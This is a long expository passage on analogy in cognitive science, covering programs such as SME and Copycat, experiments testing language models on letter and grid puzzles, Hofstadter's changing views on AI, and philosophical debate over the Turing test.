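The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a rival account, structure mapping, in 1983. She divides the use of analogy into several processes, which include retrieving a past case, matching it with the present one and drawing inferences. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, does the matching. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, set out its main constraints:

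- Each item in one situation matches at most one item in the other.
- If two statements match, the things they refer to must match as well.
- A match that preserves a connected system of relations is better than one that preserves isolated facts.

Brian Falkenhainer's program Phineas used SME to learn physics. In one test it received a description of a hot brick in cold water and had no theory of heat with which to explain what happened. It searched its stored examples for something that had behaved similarly, and found a case of liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. In simplified form, it had to match these descriptions:

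| Liquid | Brick and water |
|---|---|
| The pressure in A is greater than in B | The temperature of the brick is greater than that of the water |
| The two pressures become equal | The two temperatures become equal |
| Liquid flows from A to B | (nothing yet) |

The relation "greater than" appears on both sides, so SME can match pressure with temperature, A with the brick, and B with the water. It then fills the gap on the right by inferring that something flows from the brick to the water. Phineas still has to find a path for the flow, so it uses the fact that an object immersed in a liquid is in contact with it. It then runs a simulation to check that the new theory explains the observations.

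SME generally requires relations such as "greater than" to be identical on both sides of an analogy, while Copycat lets one relation slip to another. But SME can match quantities as different as pressure and temperature without anyone specifying that they are related, whereas Copycat can make only the slippages its designers provided for.

### May a program start with a ready-made description?

In 1992, Hofstadter, Robert French and David Chalmers objected that programs such as SME start after the hardest work is done. These programs are given a short list of statements about a situation, but a person who hears about a war or a divorce has to decide what matters, and that depends partly on what he compares it with. They concluded that building a description and using it cannot be separated, even in principle. A programmer who writes the descriptions by hand has therefore already done much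 of the thinking.

Hofstadter later illustrated the danger with ACME, a program by Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard that also matches descriptions. One example compared the start of the 1991 Gulf War with the start of the Second World War. A person had reduced the Gulf War to the statements that Saddam was president of Iraq and that Iraq invaded Kuwait. Hofstadter pointed out that these have the same structure as "5 is greater than 2" and "2 is twice 1". A program that went by structure alone would match Saddam with 5, Iraq with 2 and Kuwait with 1. ACME could also use similarities of meaning, but a person had to tell it which words were similar.

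Forbus and colleagues replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. Biologists learned a great deal by studying breathing and blood circulation separately, though neither works without the other. Forbus's group thought a program could make a rough description, compare it with something, and use the result to improve the description.

They apply this to an experiment in which people compared drawings of creatures. One creature had a hand that people could see as having three prongs or four. People who compared it with a three-pronged creature said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged creature said that both had four. The experiment supports Hofstadter's claim that comparison changes what people perceive, but it doesn't show that perceiving and comparing are a single process, because people could have alternated between the two.

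Forbus and colleagues also accused Hofstadter's group of doing what it criticised. Copycat receives letters as symbols, with no information about their shapes, so it could never discover that b and p look alike when flipped. Its designers also chose which concepts could slip and how easily. By the critics' rough count, Copycat uses 26 kinds of relation and property, compared with 174 in Phineas. They used a puzzle to show how this limits Copycat. If abc changes to abd, should Mercury, Venus, Earth become Mercury, Venus, Mars or Mercury, Venus, Jupiter? SME could choose Mars if given each planet's distance from the sun and each letter's place in the alphabet. Copycat would first need a link between being closer to the sun and coming earlier in the alphabet.

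The critics seem right about the claim of principle, because Phineas compared situations, added to its descriptions and compared again, even though its matching program was a separate part. Hofstadter's practical complaint still holds, because Phineas started with a description of the brick in terms of temperature, and choosing those terms is a large part of explaining heat. Copycat chooses more of its own terms, but it works only on strings of letters.

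Burns and Holyoak (1994) reported that a competing program, ACME, could produce the most common answers that people and Copycat give to letter puzzles. It also produced some answers that people give but Copycat cannot.

### Could the thesis be false?

Forbus and colleagues called the claim that analogy is high-level perception "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal". Hofstadter's essay is open to the same charge. It relies on the premise that no new thing is exactly like an old one. That is true of everything, so any use of a concept counts as an analogy, whatever goes on in the person's head.

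Suppose someone wants to know whether 91 is a prime number. She tries dividing it by 2, 3 and 5, then finds that it is 7 times 13. She is applying the concept "prime" by following a definition, and she doesn't need to compare 91 with any other number to do so. Hofstadter could answer that she recognised a division problem by its similarity to earlier ones. But if that makes her reasoning an analogy, it is hard to imagine any thought that wouldn't be one.

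Hofstadter conceded that his view might be too ambitious and even somewhat wrong, but wrote that good ideas often begin by claiming too much. That is a reasonable way to defend a new idea, but it reduces the claim that analogy is everything to a slogan, and the evidence has to address a narrower claim.

Copycat provides a narrower claim, because it specifies a process that psychologists can compare with human thinking. If people think this way, for example, someone who has found one reversal in a puzzle should find a second more easily. Mitchell compared Copycat's answers with people's, and Forbus and colleagues describe the results of her first experiment as mixed.

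Research on memory raises a different difficulty. In experiments, a new story usually reminds people of earlier stories with similar characters and settings, and less often of stories that share only a deeper structure. People are much better at matching structure when they see two stories side by side. Forbus and colleagues conclude that retrieving a past case is a cruder process than comparing it with the present one. Hofstadter's memory of the pier, which had almost nothing on the surface in common with an anagram, would then be unusual.

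The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, writing in the same book as Hofstadter, gave some reason to doubt this. He had found that people draw structural analogies more readily outside the laboratory. In the debate before Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, for instance, most of the analogies came from outside politics. But speakers and writers choose which analogies to use, and may discard many superficial ones first. The evidence still favours separate processes for retrieving and comparing, and Hofstadter's broad use of "analogy" makes the difference easy to miss.

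### Did Copycat ever leave the alphabet?

Forbus and colleagues also complained that a program confined to letters cannot carry ideas from one field to another, which they considered the most important thing people do with analogy. But Hofstadter and Mitchell meant "successor" to stand for any relationship, such as "neighbour of" or "friend of", and a group such as abc to stand for a family or a neighbourhood. They left out the sounds and shapes of letters because they wanted to study how concepts slip in general.

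Hofstadter's group also tried the method on other problems, which tests how general it is. The program Tabletop finds counterparts among the objects on a café table, and Letter Spirit recognises and designs letters in different styles. Copycat keeps no record of its failures, so it may keep trying to find a successor to z after the first attempt fails. Marshall (1999) extended it in *Metacat* so that it could monitor its own actions. Harry Foundalis later wrote a program for Bongard problems, in which one has to find what distinguishes six pictures from six others. It worked from the images themselves but solved only a small number of the problems.

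These programs show that the method can handle more than letters, but not that it can handle a wide range of subjects at once, because the programmers built a new set of concepts for each small world. Mitchell acknowledged in 2001 that nobody had yet demonstrated the approach on realistic situations, which need far more concepts. No later program of this kind has come close to the range of subjects an adult can handle.

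With 60 concepts, the designers have 1,770 pairs to consider linking, and with 30,000 they have about 450 million. Most pairs would need no link, but the designers would still have to decide which ones did and how long each link should be. The obvious remedy is for the program to learn its concepts from experience, but Copycat cannot do this because it keeps nothing from one run to the next. It models how people stretch a concept they already have, but not how a child who starts with one Mummy forms the general idea of a mother.

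## Do language models make analogies as people do?

Copycat was confined to its small world because its concepts had to be linked by hand. Language models avoid this obstacle by learning their concepts from text. In 2022, psychologists began giving them letter puzzles like Hofstadter's. In the dispute that followed, Keith Holyoak, co-creator of the rival program ACME, argued that the models could reason by analogy. Melanie Mitchell, co-creator of Copycat, doubted that they did it as robustly as people.

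### GPT-3 against the students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The paper's simplest letter puzzles resembled Copycat's easiest one, in which ijk becomes ijl. In harder ones, the solver has to adapt the rule, for instance to doubled letters or to a backwards string such as lkji. The paper calls each such complication a generalisation.

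The Digit Matrices are a text version of a well-known intelligence test that uses grids of shapes. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of numbers with the last one missing. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. Because the task was new, it could not have appeared in GPT-3's training text.

The researchers gave the letter puzzles to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the matrices to 40. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' on the letter puzzles and 1.88 times on the matrices. GPT-3 would therefore have about a 64% chance of solving a letter puzzle that half the students solved, and about a 65% chance on a matrix that half solved. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one solved every matrix. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the matrix result with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose parameters anyone can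 download.

GPT-3 also tended to fail on the kinds of letter puzzle that students found hard (a correlation of 0.7), which Webb and colleagues took as a sign of a humanlike process. Another explanation is that people publish fewer solutions to problems they find difficult, so the model had less to learn from.

GPT-3 also had less work to do than a person taking the original test. The person has to pick out the shapes and notice which of their properties matter, whereas GPT-3 received the matrices as separate digits. Thirty years earlier, Hofstadter had similarly complained that a person had prepared ACME's description before the program started.

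### Changing the alphabet

Letter puzzles had been on the internet for years, so GPT-3 might have learned to solve them from examples. To test this, Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the alphabet. They told the solver to use a new order, which began with these fourteen letters:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

In one of their puzzles, xylk changes to xylb, and the solver has to change tnjr in the same way:

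1. Only the last letter of xylk changes, from k to b.
2. In the new order k is fourth and b is sixth, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the one two places later.
3. The last letter of tnjr is r, which is twelfth. The fourteenth letter is a.
4. The answer is tnja.

A solver who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would go from r to t and answer tnjt.

Hodel and West gave such puzzles to 121 students at the University of Washington, who did about as well on them as on the ordinary ones. GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six types. It still did well on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, whose answers use only letters already in the puzzle. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3 had been relying on its training data. Lewis and Mitchell reported a similar drop in performance soon afterwards in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate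 the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*.

### Was the trouble only counting?

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They pointed out that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the scrambled alphabet, and that language models were known to be bad at counting along a list. So a model might identify the analogy and still give the wrong letter.

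They tested this with a version of GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, that could write and run short programs. It usually used programs to count, though nobody told it to. It performed about as well as people when it used programs, and significantly worse without them. For comparison, 99 people were given one-step changes and 97 others were given two-step changes, like the one from k to b. People found the two-step changes harder too.

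The version of GPT-4 that could run code also typically wrote out its reasoning at length, while the researchers told the version without code to give only the answer. The improvement may therefore have come partly from writing out the reasoning. Either way, the result suggests that GPT-4 could often find the rule but had trouble applying it. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 solved the puzzles as people do, since, as Webb and colleagues acknowledged, people don't need to write a program to count letters.

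In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then ran a larger set of tests. They scrambled between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, and in some puzzles replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols. They tested 263 people recruited online and three OpenAI models. The averages below combine results from the ordinary and altered alphabets.

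| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| One | 36% | 33% | 18% | 27% |
| Two | 32% | 19% | 13% | 22% |
| Three | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

GPT-3's score in the second row is inflated because it leaves out the symbol puzzles. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. On the hardest puzzles, both people and models did badly.

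Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked directly. The models usually could, so trouble with counting explains at most part of their failures. A model might still miscount when it has to find the letter and the rule at once.

Lewis and Mitchell's matrix results are harder to explain by counting. When they moved the blank from the last square to a random one, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could locate the blank, so it had not simply misread the grid. Perhaps it did better with the blank at the end because it had learned to continue text from left to right. But when Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, the models' scores hardly changed, as one would expect if the models had learned something more abstract than number sequences.

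In another test, the solver had to choose which of two short stories resembled a third in its causes and effects. Lewis and Mitchell noticed in Webb's original data that GPT-4 picked the right story 16 times out of 18 when that story was presented first, but 11 times out of 18 when it was presented second.

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026), children and adults easily carried their methods over from familiar letters to Greek letters and then to symbols, but the language models did not.

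These experiments show that the early models had a real but fragile ability to solve analogies. They don't show what current models can do, because developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left such reasoning out of their tests.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group then looked at the rules behind the answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier variant of ARC, a well-known test of abstract reasoning on which AI models had already overtaken people.

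The researchers asked three reasoning models for a rule as well as an answer, then judged by hand whether each rule captured the designers' intended idea. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the middle one. The rule from OpenAI's o3 was to return the middle element. The rule from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was to find the rarest values, sort them and return the second smallest. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number. Claude's rule fitted all the examples and produced the right answer, but it would have failed with a different numbering.

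The results below are for models that had tools for running code. The last column gives the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule.

| Solver | Correct, from text | Correct, from images | Unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | 7% |

The model figures in the last column come from the text version. People's rules also mentioned objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

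The study gives good evidence that the models often took shortcuts, but weaker evidence that people understood more of the puzzles than o3 did. People saw pictures while the models saw tables of numbers, and people given only the numbers might take similar shortcuts. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that came with people's correct answers. If we count only answers with a confirmed intended rule, people solved about 54% of all the puzzles, and o3 solved at most 55%. If every unclear human rule was the intended one, the figure for people rises to 68%.

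When working from images, the models were better at stating a puzzle's rule than at solving the puzzle. For example, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but the correct grid for only 29%. A score for correct answers can therefore overstate what a model has understood in one format and understate it in another. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

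### Tests of 2026 models

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) made its puzzles public, so recent models may have trained on them. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generates puzzles of the same kind and used it to make 1,600 new ones. They tested only models with downloadable parameters. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, gave the right grid 63% of the time. It scored 83% on puzzles about finding a centre but 33% on counting puzzles, so the weakness in counting that Webb and colleagues had identified persisted.

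Each puzzle had ten test grids, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that scored 63% would get all ten right on 63% of the puzzles if it either understood each rule completely or missed it altogether, but on only 1% if it had an independent 63% chance on every grid. The models fell between these extremes, which suggests that they understood some rules well and others only in part, or made mistakes in applying them.

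Mondorf and colleagues also examined the networks' internal activity. It clustered puzzles by what the solver had to do to the objects, such as recolour, remove or move them, even when the puzzles looked quite different. It clustered them less by the designers' concepts, such as inside and outside. So the models had learned abstractions that carried over from puzzle to puzzle, though these differed from the designers'.

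*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested a related kind of flexibility in newer commercial models. GPT-5.4 answered 91% of genuine riddles correctly, but only 44% of questions without a trick. It looked for a trick in about two thirds of those plain questions. In Hofstadter's terms, they had wrongly reminded it of riddles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided this mistake, so it isn't inherent to language models.

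### What Hofstadter expected of machines

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might tire of chess and prefer to discuss poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong about chess but didn't change his view of thinking. After it won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now saw that it didn't. He compared this to flying without flapping one's wings.

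Hofstadter was similarly doubtful about Kurzweil's forecasts. Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. In an interview with *American Scientist* the next year, Hofstadter described the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as a mixture of good ideas and rubbish that were very hard to tell apart. In 2008 he told *IEEE Spectrum* that a singularity might happen some day but probably not in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence were far more complex than its advocates believed. Allen and Greaves make a similar argument from complexity, but Hofstadter's date is much later. He told another interviewer in 2008 that if AI had come close to human intelligence within a few decades, he would have feared that human minds were not deep.

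The *Atlantic* profiled Hofstadter in 2013 as a man who had kept to his own approach while AI researchers turned to statistics and large amounts of data. He said he did not want to pass off a program's clever behaviour as intelligence when he knew it had nothing to do with intelligence. But in 2014 he told a room of about twenty Google engineers that he was terrified. Mitchell, who was there, later explained that Hofstadter was less afraid of dangerous machines than of discovering that creativity was easy to mechanise.

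Hofstadter continued his criticism in "The Shallowness of Google Translate" (2018), where he asked the program to translate into French a passage about a couple who own "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast between his and hers. He thought the program processed text without understanding what the text described. In 2022 he reported in *The Economist* that GPT-3, when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, answered 18 hours and 33 minutes.

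### The change of mind in 2023

A year later, Hofstadter told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim that it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes him comparing his terror to the approach of a tsunami. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post with long excerpts from the interview, he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014. Part of him now thought machines might eclipse people in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea.

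Hofstadter retracted both the date of his forecast and an assumption it had depended on, the complexity of the human mind. He said the mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined when he wrote his books. He also said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals run in only one direction, and that this showed he had been naive.

David Brooks of the *New York Times* telephoned Hofstadter that July and reported that Hofstadter still thought intelligence was the ability to find the essence of a complicated situation, but now believed that AI was doing this all the time. In *The Atlantic* the same month, Hofstadter complained that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him, and said he could not understand why people wanted machines to do their thinking for them.

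Mitchell had also been surprised by the progress that came from training models on huge amounts of human language and images. "I never would've dreamed it", she said on Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* in August 2026. Their surprise shows that two leading researchers on analogy had not foreseen what training could do. It is poor evidence about how the models work, because Hofstadter was reacting to their general fluency and had not tested what produced it.

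### What is left of the theory?

If language models eventually solve every analogy people can, that would refute the idea that a machine needs something like Copycat to do so. A language model has no separate codelets. Like Copycat, it has a temperature that controls how randomly it chooses, but the user or developer normally sets this in advance, whereas Copycat adjusts its temperature according to how well the work is going.

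Some early evidence on the mechanism fits the view of Hofstadter's rival Gentner better than his own. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports experiments on two small models. Researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another to see which parts changed the answer, and traced the answers to a series of stages. Roughly, some parts of the network represent the letters as variables, others continue the pattern among the variables, and later ones retrieve the letter that belongs in each place. This resembles matching a structure of relations more than Copycat's slippages. But the circuit was far from reliable. After two worked examples, one of the models, Gemma, always copied an unchanged last letter correctly, but it replaced the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet only 24% of the time when the pattern required it.

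We can build a machine that solves analogy puzzles without learning how people make analogies, just as we can build an aeroplane without learning much about how birds fly. Hofstadter made this point about chess, and it applies equally to machines that succeed at his own puzzles. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) is more hopeful, suggesting that the best models may capture some aspects of human analogy that existing theories do not cover well. To establish this, researchers would need to show that models and people make the same errors for the same reasons. The Claude rule about the second-smallest rare value suggests that models and people can reach even the same correct answer in different ways.

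Language models give some support to Hofstadter's view of what thinking requires. Systems that learned from text how concepts are related are far more general than Copycat. *ARCANA* (2026) makes the connection explicit with ConceptSIR, a puzzle-solving method in which a language model replaces Copycat's Slipnet and proposes related concepts, while short programs test those concepts on the puzzle. The models' trouble with images also supports his complaint that much of the work is in deciding how to describe a situation.

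Hofstadter's broadest claim, that analogy is everything, is no easier to test on machines than on people, because he could count anything a model does well, such as writing a program, as analogy.

Hofstadter's theory was little help to him in forecasting. In 2008 it was reasonable to believe, as he did, that thought depends on fluid concepts and that nobody knew how to build them. But to predict a delay of centuries, he also had to assume that people would need to understand fluid concepts before a machine could have them.

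## What would passing the Turing test prove?

A language model can solve an analogy puzzle by a method that few people would use, and a judge who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it did. The Turing test also relies on answers, but it lets the judge keep asking questions. Turing called it the imitation game and wanted it to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

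### Turing's rules and prediction

Turing started with a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room and sends typed questions to the other two to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

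Read literally, this makes the machine imitate a woman. But later in the paper Turing gave the other part to a man, and in a 1952 BBC discussion he said that the machine "has to pretend to be a man". Researchers have usually taken the contest to be between a machine and a person of either sex.

The interrogator can ask about anything, and the witnesses can lie. Turing had them type their answers to hide their voices and bodies, because he did not want to penalise a machine for its "inability to shine in beauty competitions". In one example, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct answer is 105721. Turing did not point out the error, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

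Turing wanted to allow machines to take the test even if their makers could not satisfactorily describe how the machines worked, so neither the engineer nor the judge needs a theory of intelligence.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. In a three-party test, that means the machine would win at least 30% of the time. Turing offered this figure only as a forecast, though people often treat it as his pass mark. A stricter standard is 50%, at which the judge does no better than guessing. He said on the BBC that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in a harder test with no questions barred.

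### A definition, evidence or a thought experiment?

In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block presents the Turing test as an attempt to define intelligence as the ability to pass it. Turing's paper doesn't fit this reading well. He admitted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. So he seems to have thought that a machine could fail the test and still think.

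In 1976 the philosopher James Moor proposed that passing the test would be good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion. The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected that a machine's program would explain a pass better than thinking would. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, reviewing their exchange in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), reports that Moor considered intelligence at least as good an explanation. But the two explanations don't really compete, because in Marr's terms they belong to different levels. We still call a person intelligent after learning that her neurons produced her replies.

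A third reading is that the game is a thought experiment. Gonçalves (2020) argues in a doctoral thesis that Turing cannot have meant it as anything else. Turing did write that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones then available. But he also forecast a percentage. In 1952 he described a jury that would judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that its members could not just answer "machine" every time. He would hardly have needed this precaution if he thought nobody would ever run the test.

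Moor's reading is the most useful one for recognising an intelligent machine, because it lets us ask how strong the evidence is.

### Why conversation is hard to fake

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet prompted by its own feelings. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which a machine defends a sonnet that begins with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

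To answer four questions, the witness needs to know about metre, flattery, Dickens and what makes a day typical. The examiner can also base each question on the last answer, so nobody can prepare by memorising a few good replies.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test in a 1985 essay, "Can Machines Think?", by comparing it to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all four will almost certainly have thousands of other attractions, though these four don't in themselves make it great. Dennett admitted that a small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, athletes and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. But this would only work if the town's officials knew the list in advance, and in the Turing test the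 judge can make up new questions during the conversation.

Dennett had seen how this works with a real program, CYRUS, which answered questions as if it were the American diplomat Cyrus Vance. When he asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no, although it handled many similar questions perfectly.

Hofstadter (1981) made the case in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* through an argument between three students. Sandy, a philosophy student, compares the judge to a physicist who fires particles at a target too small to see and infers its structure from how they scatter. Chris, a physics student, objects that the judge can only guess at structures that might explain the behaviour, and that minds are much more complicated than atoms.

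Chris's objection applies to language models, but Sandy's method can often reveal when a right answer rests on a shortcut. For example, renumbering the colours would have exposed Claude's rule about the second-smallest rare value. A judge who varies the questions this way learns much more than one who only counts correct answers.

### Gullible judges and suspicious ones

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychotherapist by searching for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it found "father" and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA privately. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, used the story to argue that it would be silly to make intelligence depend on how easily people are fooled.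 He also warned that a judge might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical.

ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to find its limits. A program called Parry did better by imitating a paranoid patient, and some psychiatrists could not reliably tell it from a real one. But as Sandy points out, a paranoid patient can become defensive and change the subject, which prevents the judge from probing. An expert judge would be suspicious of constant evasion.

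Experts can also be too suspicious. In 1983, students at the University of Kansas invited Hofstadter to question Nicolai, supposedly a language program developed by the US Army. Three students were actually typing the replies downstairs. Hofstadter jumped between subjects for about an hour to find the program's weaknesses. When he asked what arms were, the students replied that the information was classified, and they also sent fake error messages. He attributed one clever answer after another to a large bag of tricks, and only began to doubt this explanation near the end.

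The hoax is a reason to be wary of experts' expectations, but it was not a fair trial of Turing's game. Hofstadter had no second witness to compare with the first and no reason to think he might be talking to people. In a three-party test, he could have asked both witnesses the same questions and would only have had to decide which was the human.

### Block's machine

Block wanted an argument that did not depend on anyone's gullibility. He supposed that we could say exactly what counts as a sensible reply, and described a machine that would always give one. Its programmers first list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which all the second speaker's lines are sensible. They record the list on tape, and the machine uses it as follows:

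1. The judge types a sentence, for example "Do you like jazz?"
2. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line, perhaps "Only when I'm cooking."
3. The judge types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one and prints its fourth line.
4. It continues in this way until the hour is up.

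To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine could then hold any conversation for an hour, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly only because he copies each one's moves against the other.

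Block considered the objection that the list would be too long. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block assumed, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences:

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations

Block described a smaller version of his machine, which stores one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Only the judge's 50 sentences then vary, but that still leaves 10^750 branches, far more than the about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

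Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute. He was right about that. If we can coherently describe a machine that passes every hour-long test by looking up its replies, then "intelligent" cannot simply mean "able to pass".

He also suggested that a smaller table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. But nobody has shown that this would work. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes that anyone using Block's argument should have to assume a complete table, not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks".

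### Why nobody could build the table

Shieber accepted Block's point about definitions but thought it did not matter for any machine that could exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculated how long a machine could keep talking if it had memorised every possible conversation.

People speak about 200 words a minute, and Shieber estimated that each word carries about 5 bits of information. That is 16.7 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. He then made an absurdly generous assumption about storage. The machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10^-35 metres across. Its capacity is about 2^610 bits. If each conversation takes up only one bit, the longest test it can pass is:

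610 bits ÷ 16.7 bits per second ≈ 37 seconds

Making the machine ten times as wide would add little more than half a second. It would also be useless, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. After allowing for signal travel time, Shieber reduced the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

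If a machine can reply sensibly to whatever a judge says for five minutes, we can infer without examining how it works that it must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

Shieber had dealt with another problem in 2007, that a machine could pass by luck, as a monkey at a typewriter could. He compared the test to an interactive proof, in which someone checks a claim by posing random challenges when checking it directly would take too long. If someone making a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each challenge, their chance of passing 20 in a row is about one in a million.

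Suppose a machine can answer fewer than half of all possible questions properly. By Shieber's calculation, the chance that it gets more than three quarters of 100 randomly chosen questions right is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 1 in 10^27. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for passing a long test.

But this calculation assumes that the judge picks questions at random from the whole range, and real judges do not. Jones and Bergen (2025) found in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges made small talk in 61% of games. Passing such a test shows that a machine is good at small talk, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine can handle a legal argument or a proof.

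Ruling out complete memorisation leaves many other methods, such as combining remembered phrases with rules that work for common questions but fail for rare ones. Shieber claimed only to have answered Block, and left open whether another argument might show that passing is not enough.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against his rules and sends back other characters, which the people outside take for a fluent speaker's answers. The man still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand anything merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols.

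Defenders of AI gave the "systems reply", which holds that the man is only one part of the machine and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and worked outside the room, he would be the entire system and still not understand Chinese. His critics replied that memorising the rules would create a second system in his head, which could understand Chinese even if he did not.

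A Turing test could not settle whether Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese, because both sides accept that the room gives the right answers. A longer test with a better judge would only produce more right answers. For the same reason, Searle's argument does not rule out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A room that answered scientific questions better than any scientist would meet much of Bostrom's definition, whether or not anything inside it understood the questions.

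### French and the questions only people can answer

Robert French, who later wrote with Hofstadter, argued in 1990 that the Turing test is too hard because it requires humanlike intelligence rather than intelligence in general. He imagined islanders who had seen only seagulls fly and decided that a thing could fly only if they could not tell it from a seagull on radar. Aeroplanes, bats and sparrows would fail their test even though they can fly.

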